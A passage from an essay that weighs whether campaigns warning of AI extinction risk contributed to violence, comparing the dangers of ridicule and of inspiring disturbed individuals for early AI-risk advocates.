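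Advances in AI, rather than the campaigns, may have caused both the change in public opinion and the violence. AI became very powerful between 2023 and 2026, and it would have frightened people even if no one had organised a march. Kaczynski sent his bombs when no campaign against AI existed. Nobody can observe what would have happened since 2023 with the same advances in AI but no campaigns.

People who blame the warnings for the violence can fairly point to the words "impending extinction". Moreno-Gama is unlikely to have picked up that fear at a neo-Luddite meeting, but by 2026 he could have heard it almost anywhere, including from the AI companies. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had himself signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. If every campaigner had stayed silent, a worried young man could still have learned from Altman that AI might end the human race, but he would have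 heard less about preventing it through treaties and lawful protest.

Ridicule, the danger that early writers on AI risk would have found easiest to imagine, turned out to be bearable for people who were already famous. That does not prove that it would have been bearable in 2005. Bengio could sign the pause letter because readers knew his work and had tried ChatGPT themselves. A campaigner in 2005 would have had no supporter of Bengio's standing and no ChatGPT to point to, and might have lost what little credibility they had by making a demand that no government was ready to hear. Experience since 2023 is therefore a stronger argument against advising silence in 2022 than against keeping quiet in the first years after Joy's essay.

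The fear of violence has proved better founded than the fear of ridicule. Someone who declined to campaign in 2010 because a disturbed person might act on the message was worrying about a real possibility. The Stop AI founder is a closer example than Moreno-Gama, because he came from inside a campaign. But that possibility was a reason to take precautions, such as publicly committing to nonviolence and being ready to call the police, and Stop AI had done both. If he had brooded over the same ideas alone, he might have had no colleagues to notice that he had changed.
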